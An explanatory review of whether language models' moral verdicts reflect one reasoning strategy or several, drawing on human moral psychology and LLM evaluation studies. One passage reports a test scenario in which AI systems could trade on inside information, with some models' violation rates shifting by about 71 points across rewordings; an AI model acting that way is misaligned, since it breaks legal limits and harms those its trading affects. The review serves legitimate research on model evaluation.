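# Whether language models' moral judgements come from one reasoning strategy or several

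## What does it mean to ask whether a model has one moral strategy or several?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models for moral advice, and researchers study their moral judgement much as psychologists study people's, using short dilemmas with a choice of answers. A model that is shown the same dilemma many times sometimes gives different answers. The variation might be noise around one way of judging, a switch between several, or a sign that the model has no stable way of judging.

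Suppose Anna has promised a colleague not to tell anyone that he drinks at work. She learns that he has been drinking today and will drive a delivery van this evening. May she break her promise and warn the manager? An experimenter asks a model to answer "yes" or "no" in 100 separate conversations and gets 50 of each.

Different processes could produce that count. Perhaps the model uses one strategy, weighing the promise against the possible crash, and the two are about equal, so chance decides each run. Or perhaps it uses two strategies, each without hesitation. In half the runs it follows the rule that promises must be kept and answers "no", and in the other half it compares outcomes and answers "yes". The answers may also have nothing to do with morality. If the experimenter listed "yes" first in 50 conversations and "no" first in the other 50, a model that always picks the first option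 would give the same total.

Changing Anna's question is more useful than asking it another 10,000 times, which would do little except make the 50% estimate more precise. The table shows what each process predicts when the stakes rise (the colleague will drive a school bus), when they fall (he will only be late for a meeting), and when the experimenter always lists "yes" first. The figures for the single strategy assume a standard S-shaped response, $p(\text{yes}) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is how much more the harm weighs than the promise, in units of the noise. Here $d$ is 0 for the van, 3 for the bus and −3 for the meeting.

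| Share of "yes" answers | Van | School bus | Late for a meeting | Van, "yes" always first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strategy, near its tie | 50% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Two strategies, half the runs each | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks the first option | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

These rows are idealised. If the promise-keeping rule had an exception for children's lives, the two-strategy model would answer "yes" about the bus every time and look much more like the single-strategy model. To tell them apart, researchers would then need to ask many related questions and formally test whether a mixture (a set of strategies, each with some probability of governing a given answer) fits the answers better than one noisy strategy.

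The processes can also combine. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, had ten leading models rate both courses of action in twenty dilemmas on numerical scales, then put the same dilemmas to them as yes/no questions in varied forms. The form of the question hardly affected the verdict when a model's ratings clearly favoured one course, but the answer word and the printed order had a large effect when the ratings were nearly tied. So a model whose verdict in Anna's case depends on option order might still be using a moral strategy, but one that doesn't clearly favour either option in that case.

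### One policy, possibly several strategies

The term "policy", from reinforcement learning (the training of systems by reward), helps to state the question exactly. A language model's policy is its whole mapping from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) writes it as $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$.

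A model with fixed weights and settings has exactly one policy, so counting policies cannot show whether it has one strategy or several. Every row of the table has one policy, including the row with two strategies, because "follow the rule half the time, compare outcomes half the time" is itself a mapping from prompts to probabilities. The weights and settings must be fixed because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as Huang documents.

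A strategy is narrower than a policy. It is a way of reaching moral verdicts that someone can state and that predicts answers to new cases. The question is whether one strategy, several or none best describes the model's single policy. A complete list of past prompts and answers describes those answers perfectly, but it is not a strategy because it doesn't predict the answer to any other prompt. The right answer is "none" when every description that fits the old cases also fails to predict answers to new ones.

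The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Many procedures can solve the same problem, so a record of a model's answers can narrow down its strategy but not fully determine it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the procedure is also hard to recover from the model itself, because it has billions of automatically tuned parameters.

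The claim that a model has several moral strategies can be weak or strong. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted mixtures of rankings to models' repeated choices. They make only the weak claim, that the choices look *as if* several rankings had generated them. The strong claim is that separate computations inside the network produce the verdicts, and testing it requires measurements of the network.

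For a single dilemma, how many strategies to count is a matter of taste. "Keep promises unless someone could die" could equally be one strategy with an exception or two strategies with a switch between them. Over many dilemmas, the count is less arbitrary. Suppose the same promise-keeping rule predicts a model's answers about secrets, debts and appointments, and the same comparison of outcomes predicts its answers about triage and theft. Then a two-part description works better than one rule with a long list of exceptions. Some cases will still be borderline.

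### The ethical vocabulary

Philosophers sort moral reasons into families, or ethical frameworks, and researchers borrow the names to label what models write.

- **Consequentialism** judges an act by its outcomes. Anna should warn the manager if that leaves people better off than silence would. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, adds up everyone's welfare and counts each person equally.
- **Deontology** holds that duties and rights limit what a person may do, even when crossing the limit would bring about more good. Anna's promise has a hold on her whatever the totals.
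- **Virtue ethics** starts from character and asks what an honest, loyal and courageous person would do in Anna's place.
- **Contractualism** looks for principles that people could justify to one another. Could anybody reasonably reject a principle that releases Anna from her promise when strangers' lives are at risk?

Moral Foundations Theory is a psychological theory of how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to. It proposes a small number of distinct, universal concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which different people weigh differently. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) used the theory to build a test in which five models read pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of one of these concerns, and chose the worse violation.

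A moral framework differs from a reasoning strategy because the same framework can support either verdict. A consequentialist may tell Anna to keep quiet because workplaces depend on trust, and a deontologist may tell her to speak because the duty to protect life outranks the promise. A response that cites consequences therefore does not show that the model reached its verdict by comparing them. Similarly, Huang labels one option in every dilemma as cost–benefit and the other as rule-following, but these labels only describe the option a model chose and don't show how it reached that choice.

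### How a model produces an answer

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and a formula turns the scores into next-token probabilities. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how much the differences between scores count. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the formula as

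$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the score of token $i$. If only "yes" and "no" are in play and "yes" leads by one unit, it wins 73% of draws at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero the leading answer wins every time. An exact tie stays at 50% at any temperature above zero.

Buchanan and Foster prove that this formula is mathematically equivalent to adding random noise to the value of each option and choosing the highest total. This doesn't prove the "one strategy plus noise" account, because the equivalence holds for any scores, however the network arrived at them, and the scores may themselves shift with the order of the options. Temperature doesn't explain all hedging either. Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1, and some switched abruptly from "no" to "yes" as their ratings of the two courses of action crossed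 over, while others gave mixed answers across a wide range of dilemmas.

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, sampling each token, so the same model could easily use different strategies on different runs. One run might happen to start with Anna's promise and another with the van, and each might then reach a near-certain verdict. A researcher who reads the choice from the first token of an answer with no trace before it, as Wasson and colleagues did, cannot see this split develop.

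The scores come from training. A base model learns only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three parts: practice on examples of instructions and good responses, adjustment towards responses that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" named the president and then continued with scraps of web text about gambling law and plant varieties, while a post-trained model answered in two sentences. Chawla and colleagues suggest that both stages could leave several value systems in one model, because millions of authors wrote the text and many annotators gave the feedback, but they did not test this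 explanation.

### Where the answers vary

"The answers vary" says little until one adds what changed between them and what stayed the same.

The most visible differences are between models. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review of mostly older systems, describes a study in which seven models judged more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. Agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But GPT-4's agreement with itself was 0.85 and Claude's was 0.89, compared with 0.37 for Llama 2. Models can therefore disagree with each other while most of them are individually consistent, so disagreement between models is not evidence that any one of them mixes several strategies.

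A single model can also treat different dilemmas differently. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, slightly changed the descriptions of dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a family member. Across 22 models, most of the average shifts were towards breaking the rule, by 5 to 15 percentage points. A single strategy that gives some weight to benefits, suffering and family ties would produce the same shifts, so this result is not yet evidence of several strategies.

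Rewording a scenario leaves the morally relevant facts unchanged, so a moral strategy gives no reason to change the verdict. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports on a scenario in which an AI system can trade on inside information. The experimenters varied the names, formatting and phrasing, kept the decision constant, and drew 300 samples for each version. For DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, the rate of violations differed by about 71 percentage points between versions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports much less variation. Across five rewordings, the standard deviation was only 2.5% of the mean for scores from scenario decisions and 9.3% for scores from a values questionnaire. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the smaller figures are for a model's overall score on each value, where changes in individual answers may cancel out.

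Variation across repeated samples of one wording is different from variation between wordings, and Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, showed how to separate them. They asked each question in six forms (three templates, two orders of the options) and measured uncertainty by entropy, $H = -\sum p \log_2 p$, which is 0 bits for an answer that never varies and 1 bit for an even split. If one model splits 50/50 under all six forms, and another always answers "yes" under three and "no" under the other three, both show 50% and 1 bit when the forms are pooled. But the average entropy *within* a form is 1 bit for the first model and 0 for the second, because the second model's answers vary only between forms. In general, with the forms weighted equally, pooled entropy is the sum of a within-form part and a between-form part. The model that picks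 the first-listed option in Anna's case has only the between-form part. A model near its tie and a model with two strategies can both have only the within-form part, in which case entropy does not distinguish them.

Models may now split evenly between answers less often than they did. Most of the models that Scherrer and colleagues surveyed in 2023 were uncertain in ambiguous dilemmas. When Sauter and Schirmer reused some of those dilemmas, 19 of their 22 models leaned towards following the rule, and newer releases from most companies leaned further. We also can't tell from a firm answer how many strategies a model uses, because different strategies can give the same answer.

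Finally, a model's reasoning can vary within a single trace. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, labelled the ethical framework at each step of traces from six models. The framework changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of consecutive steps, and fewer than a fifth of the traces used a single framework throughout. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which compares traces across languages, the moral values in the text stay fairly stable through the early and middle steps and vary more towards the end. Such switching may still come from a single strategy. For example, a model that always mentions the promise, then the danger, then the promise again, and always concludes "yes", may have one strategy of considering both.

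### Why the answer matters

Testers want to know what a model will do in cases they didn't test. In Anna's example, the 50% test result could come from one strategy near a tie or from two strategies. A tester who assumes one strategy would expect the model to warn about the school bus in 95% of runs, but if the model has two, it will keep the secret in half of them.

Forecasts also fail when a model's answers follow the wording of an item more closely than its meaning. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports an experiment in which small edits changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People gave an average rating of 2.56 to someone who pays off debts before buying "things for themselves". When that phrase became "food for their children", their rating fell to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. A tester who took the model's approval of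 the original item for a judgement about responsibility would have wrongly predicted its answer to the edited one. Good moral performance need not reflect moral competence, the capacity to respond to the considerations that matter. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that evaluations put too much weight on whether verdicts are accurate and too little on the reasoning, which makes most of them poorly suited to detecting the difference.

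Whether an average score is meaningful also depends on how many strategies a model has. An average of 50% is a fair summary of every run for a model near its tie, but it describes neither strategy of a model that has two, and a person who asks Anna's question gets a single answer rather than an average. Averaging can also produce an aggregation artefact, a pattern that appears in the averaged answers but in none of the sets that went into the average. Wasson and colleagues tested each model on twelve sets of choices, then pooled the sets. After pooling, four of the five models appeared to rank moral values consistently, with nearly the same ranking. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

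## Which strategies do people use when they judge right and wrong?

Most current theories of moral judgement allow for people using more than one strategy, but they differ on what the strategies are and what makes a person use one rather than another. Only a few experiments have followed individuals closely enough to show which strategy each person uses. Averages can hide differences between people, just as they can hide differences between a model's sets of answers.

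### Emotion, calculation and rules

The best-known account, the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, tries to explain why people judge two similar dilemmas differently. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the man, though each act kills one person to save five.

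Greene explains these judgements as a competition between two processes. The thought of pushing someone to his death triggers a fast, automatic emotional reaction against the act, while slower, more effortful reasoning compares how many people would die in each case. Diverting the trolley triggers much less emotion, so the comparison usually decides the judgement. According to the theory, typically deontological judgements tend to come from the automatic process and typically consequentialist ones from the effortful process.

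The philosopher Guy Kahane and others have objected that in dilemmas like the footbridge, the answer that saves the most lives is also the one that feels wrong. The extra effort might therefore come from resisting a strong intuition, whatever its content, rather than from comparing outcomes. In other cases, following a rule is what feels wrong. Most people think it is obviously fine to tell a small lie to spare a friend's feelings, so someone who refuses has to override an intuition to follow the rule against lying.

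A defender of the theory can reply that it describes a tendency in dilemmas about serious harm and never required every rule-based judgement to be automatic. This seems right, but it limits what we can infer about people's strategies from how much effort they make. If people can reach a rule through slow reasoning, a slow answer is not evidence that they compared outcomes.

Rule-based accounts explain the trolley verdicts without relying mainly on emotion. They hold that people classify an act by features such as whether the harm is intended or accidental, and whether it is a means to the goal or a side effect. The man on the footbridge is used as a means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track is a side effect. A rule against harming people as a means therefore produces both common verdicts, and people may apply it without being able to state it. Since either an emotional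 reaction or an unconscious rule could lead people to reject the push, we cannot tell from the verdict alone which one produced it.

### Judging by what people would agree to

Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, add agreement to outcomes and rules as a third basis for moral judgement, and call the result a "triple theory". They start from the contractualist idea that the best way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate. Real negotiation is usually too slow, so people approximate it. They can imagine how the negotiation would go, or recall how similar ones ended. They can also settle in advance how much each person's welfare counts, or which acts are forbidden, and then weigh outcomes or follow rules instead of bargaining over every case.

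The substitutes take different amounts of effort. Applying a familiar rule takes the least, weighing outcomes requires predicting how the act will affect people, and simulating a negotiation also requires guessing what each party would accept. Levine and colleagues predict that people will make more effort when a case is unusual, when the stakes are high, or when they suspect that they would gain from reopening the terms. On most days Anna would keep her promise to her colleague. The delivery van makes the case unusual and serious, so she might ask whether he would release her from the promise if he were sober, and what other drivers would say.

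The outcome people would agree to can differ from the one that produces the most total welfare. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person has no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard result in bargaining theory, maximises the *product* of the two gains. If the first person gets $x$ tokens, the product is $x \times 2(10-x)$, which is largest at $x = 5$. This split lowers the total to $15, but both people gain.

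Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise in cases where one option had the larger sum of benefits and another had the larger product. In one case, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of two others, and a rival proposal cuts it by $51 for each of the three. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 to 153), and the equal one has the larger product (132,651 to 10,201). Over many such cases, people strongly preferred the options with the larger product. In this example, though, a preference for equal shares would lead to the same choice.

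Levine and colleagues acknowledge limits to the triple theory, which some researchers also propose as a basis for AI systems. It does not explain why people condemn acts that harm nobody. It also has trouble explaining why many people think it wrong for a worker to be hired on terrible pay that he accepts because he has no alternative, even though both sides gain from the deal. A commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), disputes the role of effort, arguing that computational capacity alone does not determine which process people use. If so, knowing how much effort a case deserves would not be enough to predict which strategy people use.

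*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for simulated agreement. In its basic story, a rich stranger offers Hank $1 million to paint his neighbour's house blue. The rule about other people's property forbids this, but the neighbour would probably accept a blue house in return for a share of the money. "Virtual bargaining" means imagining that negotiation and judging the act permissible if the two would reach a deal.

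Concern for total welfare could also lead someone to approve, so one experiment used a case where the explanations predict different answers. Hank must now paint the house of Steve, a stranger whose name he picks from the phone book and whom he cannot contact. He has also read about Carol, another stranger, whose house somebody repainted by mistake. Someone who wants the money to do the most good should tell Hank to give it to charity. Someone who only sympathises with people whose houses are repainted should treat Steve and Carol alike. Someone who uses virtual bargaining should single out Steve, because Hank needs Steve's agreement and not Carol's.

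Of the 163 participants, 42.3% thought Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and 41.7% thought he should turn the stranger away. Another 1.8% chose charity, and nobody thought he should pay only Carol. The two most common answers fit virtual bargaining and a strict property rule, respectively.

Levine and colleagues point out that some of the people who refuse may be imagining a negotiation with an owner who would be furious at any price, rather than following a rule. In a further experiment, participants were more willing to accept the offer and share the money when the story described the neighbour as reasonable rather than unreasonable. To separate the two kinds of refusers, the researchers suggest telling them that the owner would happily take the money but is out of town. A strict rule-follower should still refuse, while someone who had imagined an angry owner should change their mind.

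### "What if everyone felt free to do that?"

People can imagine a negotiation between two people, but imagining one among a whole town is too hard. For larger groups, they may use universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but this test doesn't make becoming one wrong, because everyone already feels free to and most people don't want to.

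Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, designed a story in which universalization gives a different answer from the obvious alternatives. Twenty people are on holiday by a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad happens. If more than seven use it, the fish population collapses. John wants to use the hook and asks everyone else about it. In one version, none of the others are interested. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish.

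In both versions John knows that nobody else will use the hook, so using it will do no harm, and no rule forbids it. Comparing actual outcomes or consulting existing rules should therefore give the same verdict in both. Universalization should give different verdicts, because when all 20 people are interested in using the hook, the fish would disappear if they all felt free to do so. In the experiment, 76% of participants thought John's act acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everyone was.

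The model behind the prediction compares two imaginary worlds. In one, everyone feels bound not to act and nobody does. In the other, everyone feels free to act and all $n$ interested people do. If $U$ is the welfare of the group, the probability of judging the act acceptable is

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k[U(0)-U(n)]+b}}$$

where $k$ is how strongly the difference in welfare affects the judgement and $b$ is a general leaning towards one verdict. This is the same S-shaped curve as in Anna's case. Take $k = 3$ and $b = -1$ as an illustration. While $n$ is too small to hurt the fish, $U(n)$ equals $U(0)$ and the probability is 73%. If a collapse costs one unit of welfare, the probability falls to 12% once $n$ passes the threshold.

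A few rival explanations remain, one being that participants did not believe the others would hold back. But if all 19 were going to use the hook anyway, the fish would die out whether or not John used it too. Someone who expected this and judged by outcomes should object to John using the hook only when the number of interested people is near the threshold, and 19 is far above it.

Participants might instead have read the restraint of 19 people as a sign of a social norm. To test this, Levine and colleagues kept the restraint constant and changed only how many hooks it would take to destroy the fish. In both versions, everyone was interested in the hook but declined it out of commitment to traditional fishing. When more than five hooks would destroy the fish, 51% judged John's act acceptable, compared with 93% when no number of hooks would. A norm based on other people's behaviour would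 be equally strong in both versions.

Another experiment tested whose welfare people consider. In this version, John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil raises his profits however many people use it, but widespread use would kill the fish that others depend on. Acceptance still fell, from 71% when other people were not interested in using the oil to 42% when they were, so participants were considering the whole group and not just whether the practice would backfire on John.

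Universalization also doesn't fit neatly into the dual-process pairing. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) argues that it is probably slow and deliberate, because it requires a lot of information. Yet here it leads people to forbid an act that harms nobody.

### Why the average describes nobody

In the first fishing experiment each participant judged only one version, so the fall in approval from 76% to 44% could mean either that about a third of people changed their verdict completely or that everybody became somewhat less likely to approve. To find out, Levine and colleagues had each participant judge John's act six times, with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 or 19 other people interested. Some participants were told that the damage began when more than 4 people used the hook and became total at 7. For others, it began above 10 and became total at 13.

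Most people gave the same answer every time, with 55% always judging the act acceptable and 18% always judging it unacceptable. The remaining 27% gave mixed answers, and their combined approval fell most sharply at the threshold in their version of the story.

If, for simplicity, everyone in the 27% approves below the threshold and disapproves above it, overall approval falls from 82% to 55%. Here, 55% of people are not at all sensitive to what would happen if everyone felt free to act, 18% are not lenient, and 27% are highly sensitive. A researcher who saw only the averages might instead describe a typical person who is fairly lenient and moderately sensitive. The average curve drops in the right place because of the 27%, but its height or steepness is wrong for every group.

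The three groups may not correspond to three strategies. Someone who always approves may be comparing actual outcomes, or may have noticed that no rule forbids the hook. Someone who always disapproves may be following a rule of their own, or may believe, as 14.6% of participants in a separate survey did, that even one hook does damage. The 27% may include people who answered carelessly, since one stray answer out of six is enough to put someone in that group.

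A version for children gives some idea of how common stray answers might be. Of 180 children who judged two similar stories, 26 changed their verdict in the direction universalization predicts and 11 in the opposite direction. Levine and colleagues also excluded 350 of the 700 adults they recruited because they failed control questions, so the exact percentages may not hold for people in general. We can be much more confident that the average hides different patterns of judgement than we can be in the figure of 27%.

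### The same choice from different strategies

Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, looked for differences in strategy even where people make the same choice. They used real money and a variant of the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee and hopes to get some back. In their Hidden Multiplier Trust Game, the investor has ten tokens and believes that the experimenter will multiply whatever he sends by four. The real multiplier, which only the trustee knows, is sometimes two and sometimes six. The trustee then decides how many tokens to return.

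Suppose the investor sends all ten tokens. The table gives the number that a trustee would return under each strategy in its pure form.

| Trustee's strategy | Multiplier 2 (receives 20) | Multiplier 4 (receives 40) | Multiplier 6 (receives 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion: split the real total evenly | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Guilt aversion: return what the investor expects | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Moral opportunism: use whichever of these is cheaper | 10 | 20 | 20 |
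| Greed: keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a multiplier of four, three of the strategies produce the same choice, so an ordinary trust game could not distinguish them. Using the other multipliers, van Baar and colleagues classified their 57 trustees as 24 inequity-averse, 5 guilt-averse, 21 opportunists and 7 greedy. A repeat of the game with 102 people gave a very similar distribution. When the researchers fitted their model to part of a person's choices, it predicted the rest well (an average $r^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The boundaries between the groups are less firm, because the model places people on a continuous plane and many fell close to a boundary.

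The trustees played in a brain scanner, and the researchers examined the rounds with a multiplier of four. In 27 of 200 brain regions, trustees with similar strategies had more similar activity patterns than trustees with different ones. The inequity-averse, guilt-averse and opportunist groups did not differ significantly in how much they returned in those rounds, although the p-value of 0.084 does not rule out a small difference. The brain data suggest that people can reach the same decision through different processes.

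If the opportunists really switch between two motives, their brain activity should shift as well. In 19 of the 21, activity was relatively closer to the guilt-averse pattern when the multiplier was six and to the inequity-averse pattern when it was two. This is good evidence that they switch motives, but the guilt-averse pattern came from only five people, and the activity patterns cannot show what a person was thinking.

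### People who differ and people who switch

Different people may use different strategies, or each person may switch between strategies, and a group average cannot distinguish the two cases. Suppose the multiplier in a trust game is six and the investor has sent all ten tokens. If half the trustees always return 30 and the other half always return 20, the average is 25. The average is the same if every trustee returns 30 on half the rounds and 20 on the rest. Researchers can tell these populations apart only by observing the same individuals over repeated choices.

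Even with repeated choices, what looks like switching may have a simpler description. van Baar and colleagues represent every trustee with one formula for how satisfying a choice is:

$$\text{satisfaction} = \theta \times \text{payoff} - (1-\theta) \times \min(\text{guilt} + \phi,\ \text{inequity} - \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ is the trustee's greed, and $\phi$ pushes him towards one moral motive or the other. When $\phi$ is zero, the "min" picks whichever motive reduces his satisfaction less in the current round, which makes him an opportunist. Opportunists could therefore be using a single strategy, which is to follow whichever defensible rule reduces their satisfaction least. Their choices fit that description and a switch between two strategies equally well, so the case for a switch rests on the brain data.

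The opportunists' switching is also orderly, because the multiplier predicts it. It would be much harder to detect a person judging the same case by different strategies at different times. Levine and colleagues think it plausible that the same person sometimes refuses Hank's deal because rules are rules and sometimes because the neighbour would object, but their participants judged each situation only once. The trustees in the scanner were consistent across the rounds of one session, but it is unknown whether they would keep the same strategy in another task or another month.

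Researchers can test whether people switch strategies between occasions by repeating a dilemma, but people may remember their first answer and stick to it. A language model that starts each conversation afresh has no access to its earlier answers, so researchers can look for switching far more directly in models.

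## How can a strategy be inferred from a set of answers?

Answers can reveal a strategy only if rival strategies lead to different answers on some of the questions. Van Baar and colleagues made the strategies' answers differ in their trust game by changing the multiplier. Psychologists can also use more general methods, such as estimating how strongly consequences and norms each affect the answers, sorting respondents by the strategy that best predicts their choices, or testing whether the choices could come from one ranking of values or a mixture of rankings. Each method rules out some explanations but leaves others that fit equally well.

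### Separating consequences, norms and inaction

In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied a method called process dissociation to moral dilemmas. They paired a standard dilemma, in which a harmful act prevents greater harm, with one in which the act does more harm than good. Someone who judges by consequences should accept the act only in the standard dilemma, while someone who follows a rule against harm should refuse it in both.

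Let $U$ be the probability that consequences decide the answer, and $D$ the probability that the rule decides it when consequences do not. Then

$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{standard}) = (1-U)D$$
$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{more harm than good}) = U + (1-U)D$$

If people refuse 49% of the time in the standard dilemma and 79% of the time in the other, then $U = 0.79 - 0.49 = 0.30$ and $D = 0.49/(1 - 0.30) = 0.70$. But following the rule means doing nothing in both dilemmas, so $D$ also includes any general reluctance to act.

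*Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) addressed this problem by adding dilemmas in which a norm requires action. Its CNI model is a processing tree with three parameters, for consequences ($C$), norms ($N$) and inaction ($I$). The respondent answers according to the consequences with probability $C$. If they do not, they follow the norm with probability $N$. If they follow neither, they choose inaction with probability $I$ and action otherwise.

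One of their scenarios is about a police officer. In two versions the officer could torture a suspect, and in the other two the officer could stop a partner from doing so. In each pair, the suspect may have kidnapped children in one version and may only have stolen paintings in the other. The table gives the probability of acting in each version when $C = 0.3$, $N = 0.4$ and $I = 0.5$.

| Act | Consequences favour | Norm favours | Probability of acting | Value |
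|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture a suspected kidnapper | Acting | Not acting | $C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.51 |
| Torture a suspected art thief | Not acting | Not acting | $(1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.21 |
| Stop the torture of a suspected art thief | Acting | Acting | $C + (1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.79 |
| Stop the torture of a suspected kidnapper | Not acting | Acting | $(1-C)N + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$ | 0.49 |

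Researchers work backwards from the observed values to the parameters. The difference between the two torture rows gives $C = 0.51 - 0.21 = 0.30$. Subtracting the value for the kidnapper's torture from the value for stopping the art thief's gives $(1-C)N = 0.79 - 0.51 = 0.28$, so $N = 0.40$. The remaining 0.42 of answers depend on neither influence, and half of those are for action, so $I = 0.50$. Process dissociation would use only the torture rows, where people refuse 49% and 79% of the time, and would give $D = 0.70$. In the CNI model, much of this is reluctance to act.

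This separation can change the interpretation of a result. In standard dilemmas, people who score high on psychopathy accept sacrificing one person for several more often than other people do, which makes them look more utilitarian. *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making* (Gawronski, Conway and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which the high scorers had $C = 0.13$, $N = 0.00$ and $I = 0.53$, compared with 0.27, 0.36 and 0.59 for the low scorers. With these parameters, the predicted acceptance rate in a standard dilemma is 54% for the high scorers and 46% for the low scorers. The high scorers accept the act more often because the norm against it does not influence their answers, even though consequences influence them about half as much as they influence the low scorers.

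The model can also be used to test Greene's dual-process theory, which predicts that distraction weakens people's comparison of outcomes. In two experiments, a distracting task had no significant effect on $C$ but raised $I$, from 0.47 to 0.52 in one and from 0.46 to 0.55 in the other.

### One person who mixes, or many who do not

The same parameters can describe very different populations. In one, everyone goes through the tree afresh for each dilemma, with $C = 0.3$, $N = 0.4$ and $I = 0.5$. In another, 30% of people always follow consequences, 28% always follow the norm, 21% always act and 21% never act. Both populations produce exactly the four values in the table.

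The difference appears in each person's combination of answers. In the population of fixed types, 30% of people would give the full consequentialist pattern, acting in the first and third rows and not in the others. If everyone mixes, only $0.51 \times 0.79 \times 0.79 \times 0.51$, or 16%, would. If the researchers ran a second set of equivalent dilemmas, the same 30% of the first population would repeat the pattern, but only 2.6% of the second would give it both times.

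This comparison requires many answers from each person. Gawronski and colleagues' original set of 24 dilemmas was too small for reliable individual estimates, so later researchers used 48. Even with 48, estimating the parameters separately from two halves of the dilemmas gave a reliability of about 0.65 for $C$ and 0.67 for $N$, but only 0.35 for $I$.

With a language model, the comparison fails if each dilemma starts a new conversation, because the answers are then independent. If all the dilemmas share one conversation, the model may copy its earlier answers.

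### Does the CNI model measure what its labels suggest?

In *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue that a preference for inaction is often part of deontology rather than an alternative to it. "First, do no harm" is a deontological rule, and anyone who applies it consistently will prefer inaction whenever acting would hurt somebody.

They also doubt that researchers can turn a forbidden act into a required one while keeping everything else equal. The norm against killing is stronger than the norm to stop someone else from killing. Stopping a colleague also has its own consequences, such as retaliation or damage to lines of authority. An answer that the model attributes to a norm may therefore come from comparing outcomes.

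Participants may also disagree with the researchers about which norms and consequences matter. In one CNI scenario, guerrillas will behead a journalist unless somebody pays a ransom. The researchers assumed a norm in favour of saving the journalist by paying, but many people know a norm against paying ransoms. Baron and Goodwin gave this scenario and another from the CNI studies to 100 people, and asked them which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. Where the CNI researchers assumed that norms and consequences agreed, 26% to 40% of participants chose the option that both opposed. By the participants' own classifications, only 4% to 9% chose an option that both opposed. Participants classified the options on the same page as they chose, so some may have adjusted their classification to suit their choice.

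In their reply, Gawronski and colleagues accept that a preference for inaction can count as deontological and that some of their descriptions of the parameters were misleading. They still separate $N$ from $I$ because the two lead to different answers when a norm requires action. They argue that $N$ only describes behaviour. It measures how much the answers change when an act prevents harm instead of causing it, whether or not participants have a norm in mind. They found a problem with the ransom scenario, where making the act required rather than forbidden had no significant effect in six of eight studies and the opposite of the intended effect in the other two. Dropping the scenario changed the statistical significance of only one of 24 comparisons.

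This defends the model as a description of behaviour but makes it less useful for identifying strategies, because a high $N$, like a refusal to push the man off the footbridge, could come from a rule or from an emotional reaction.

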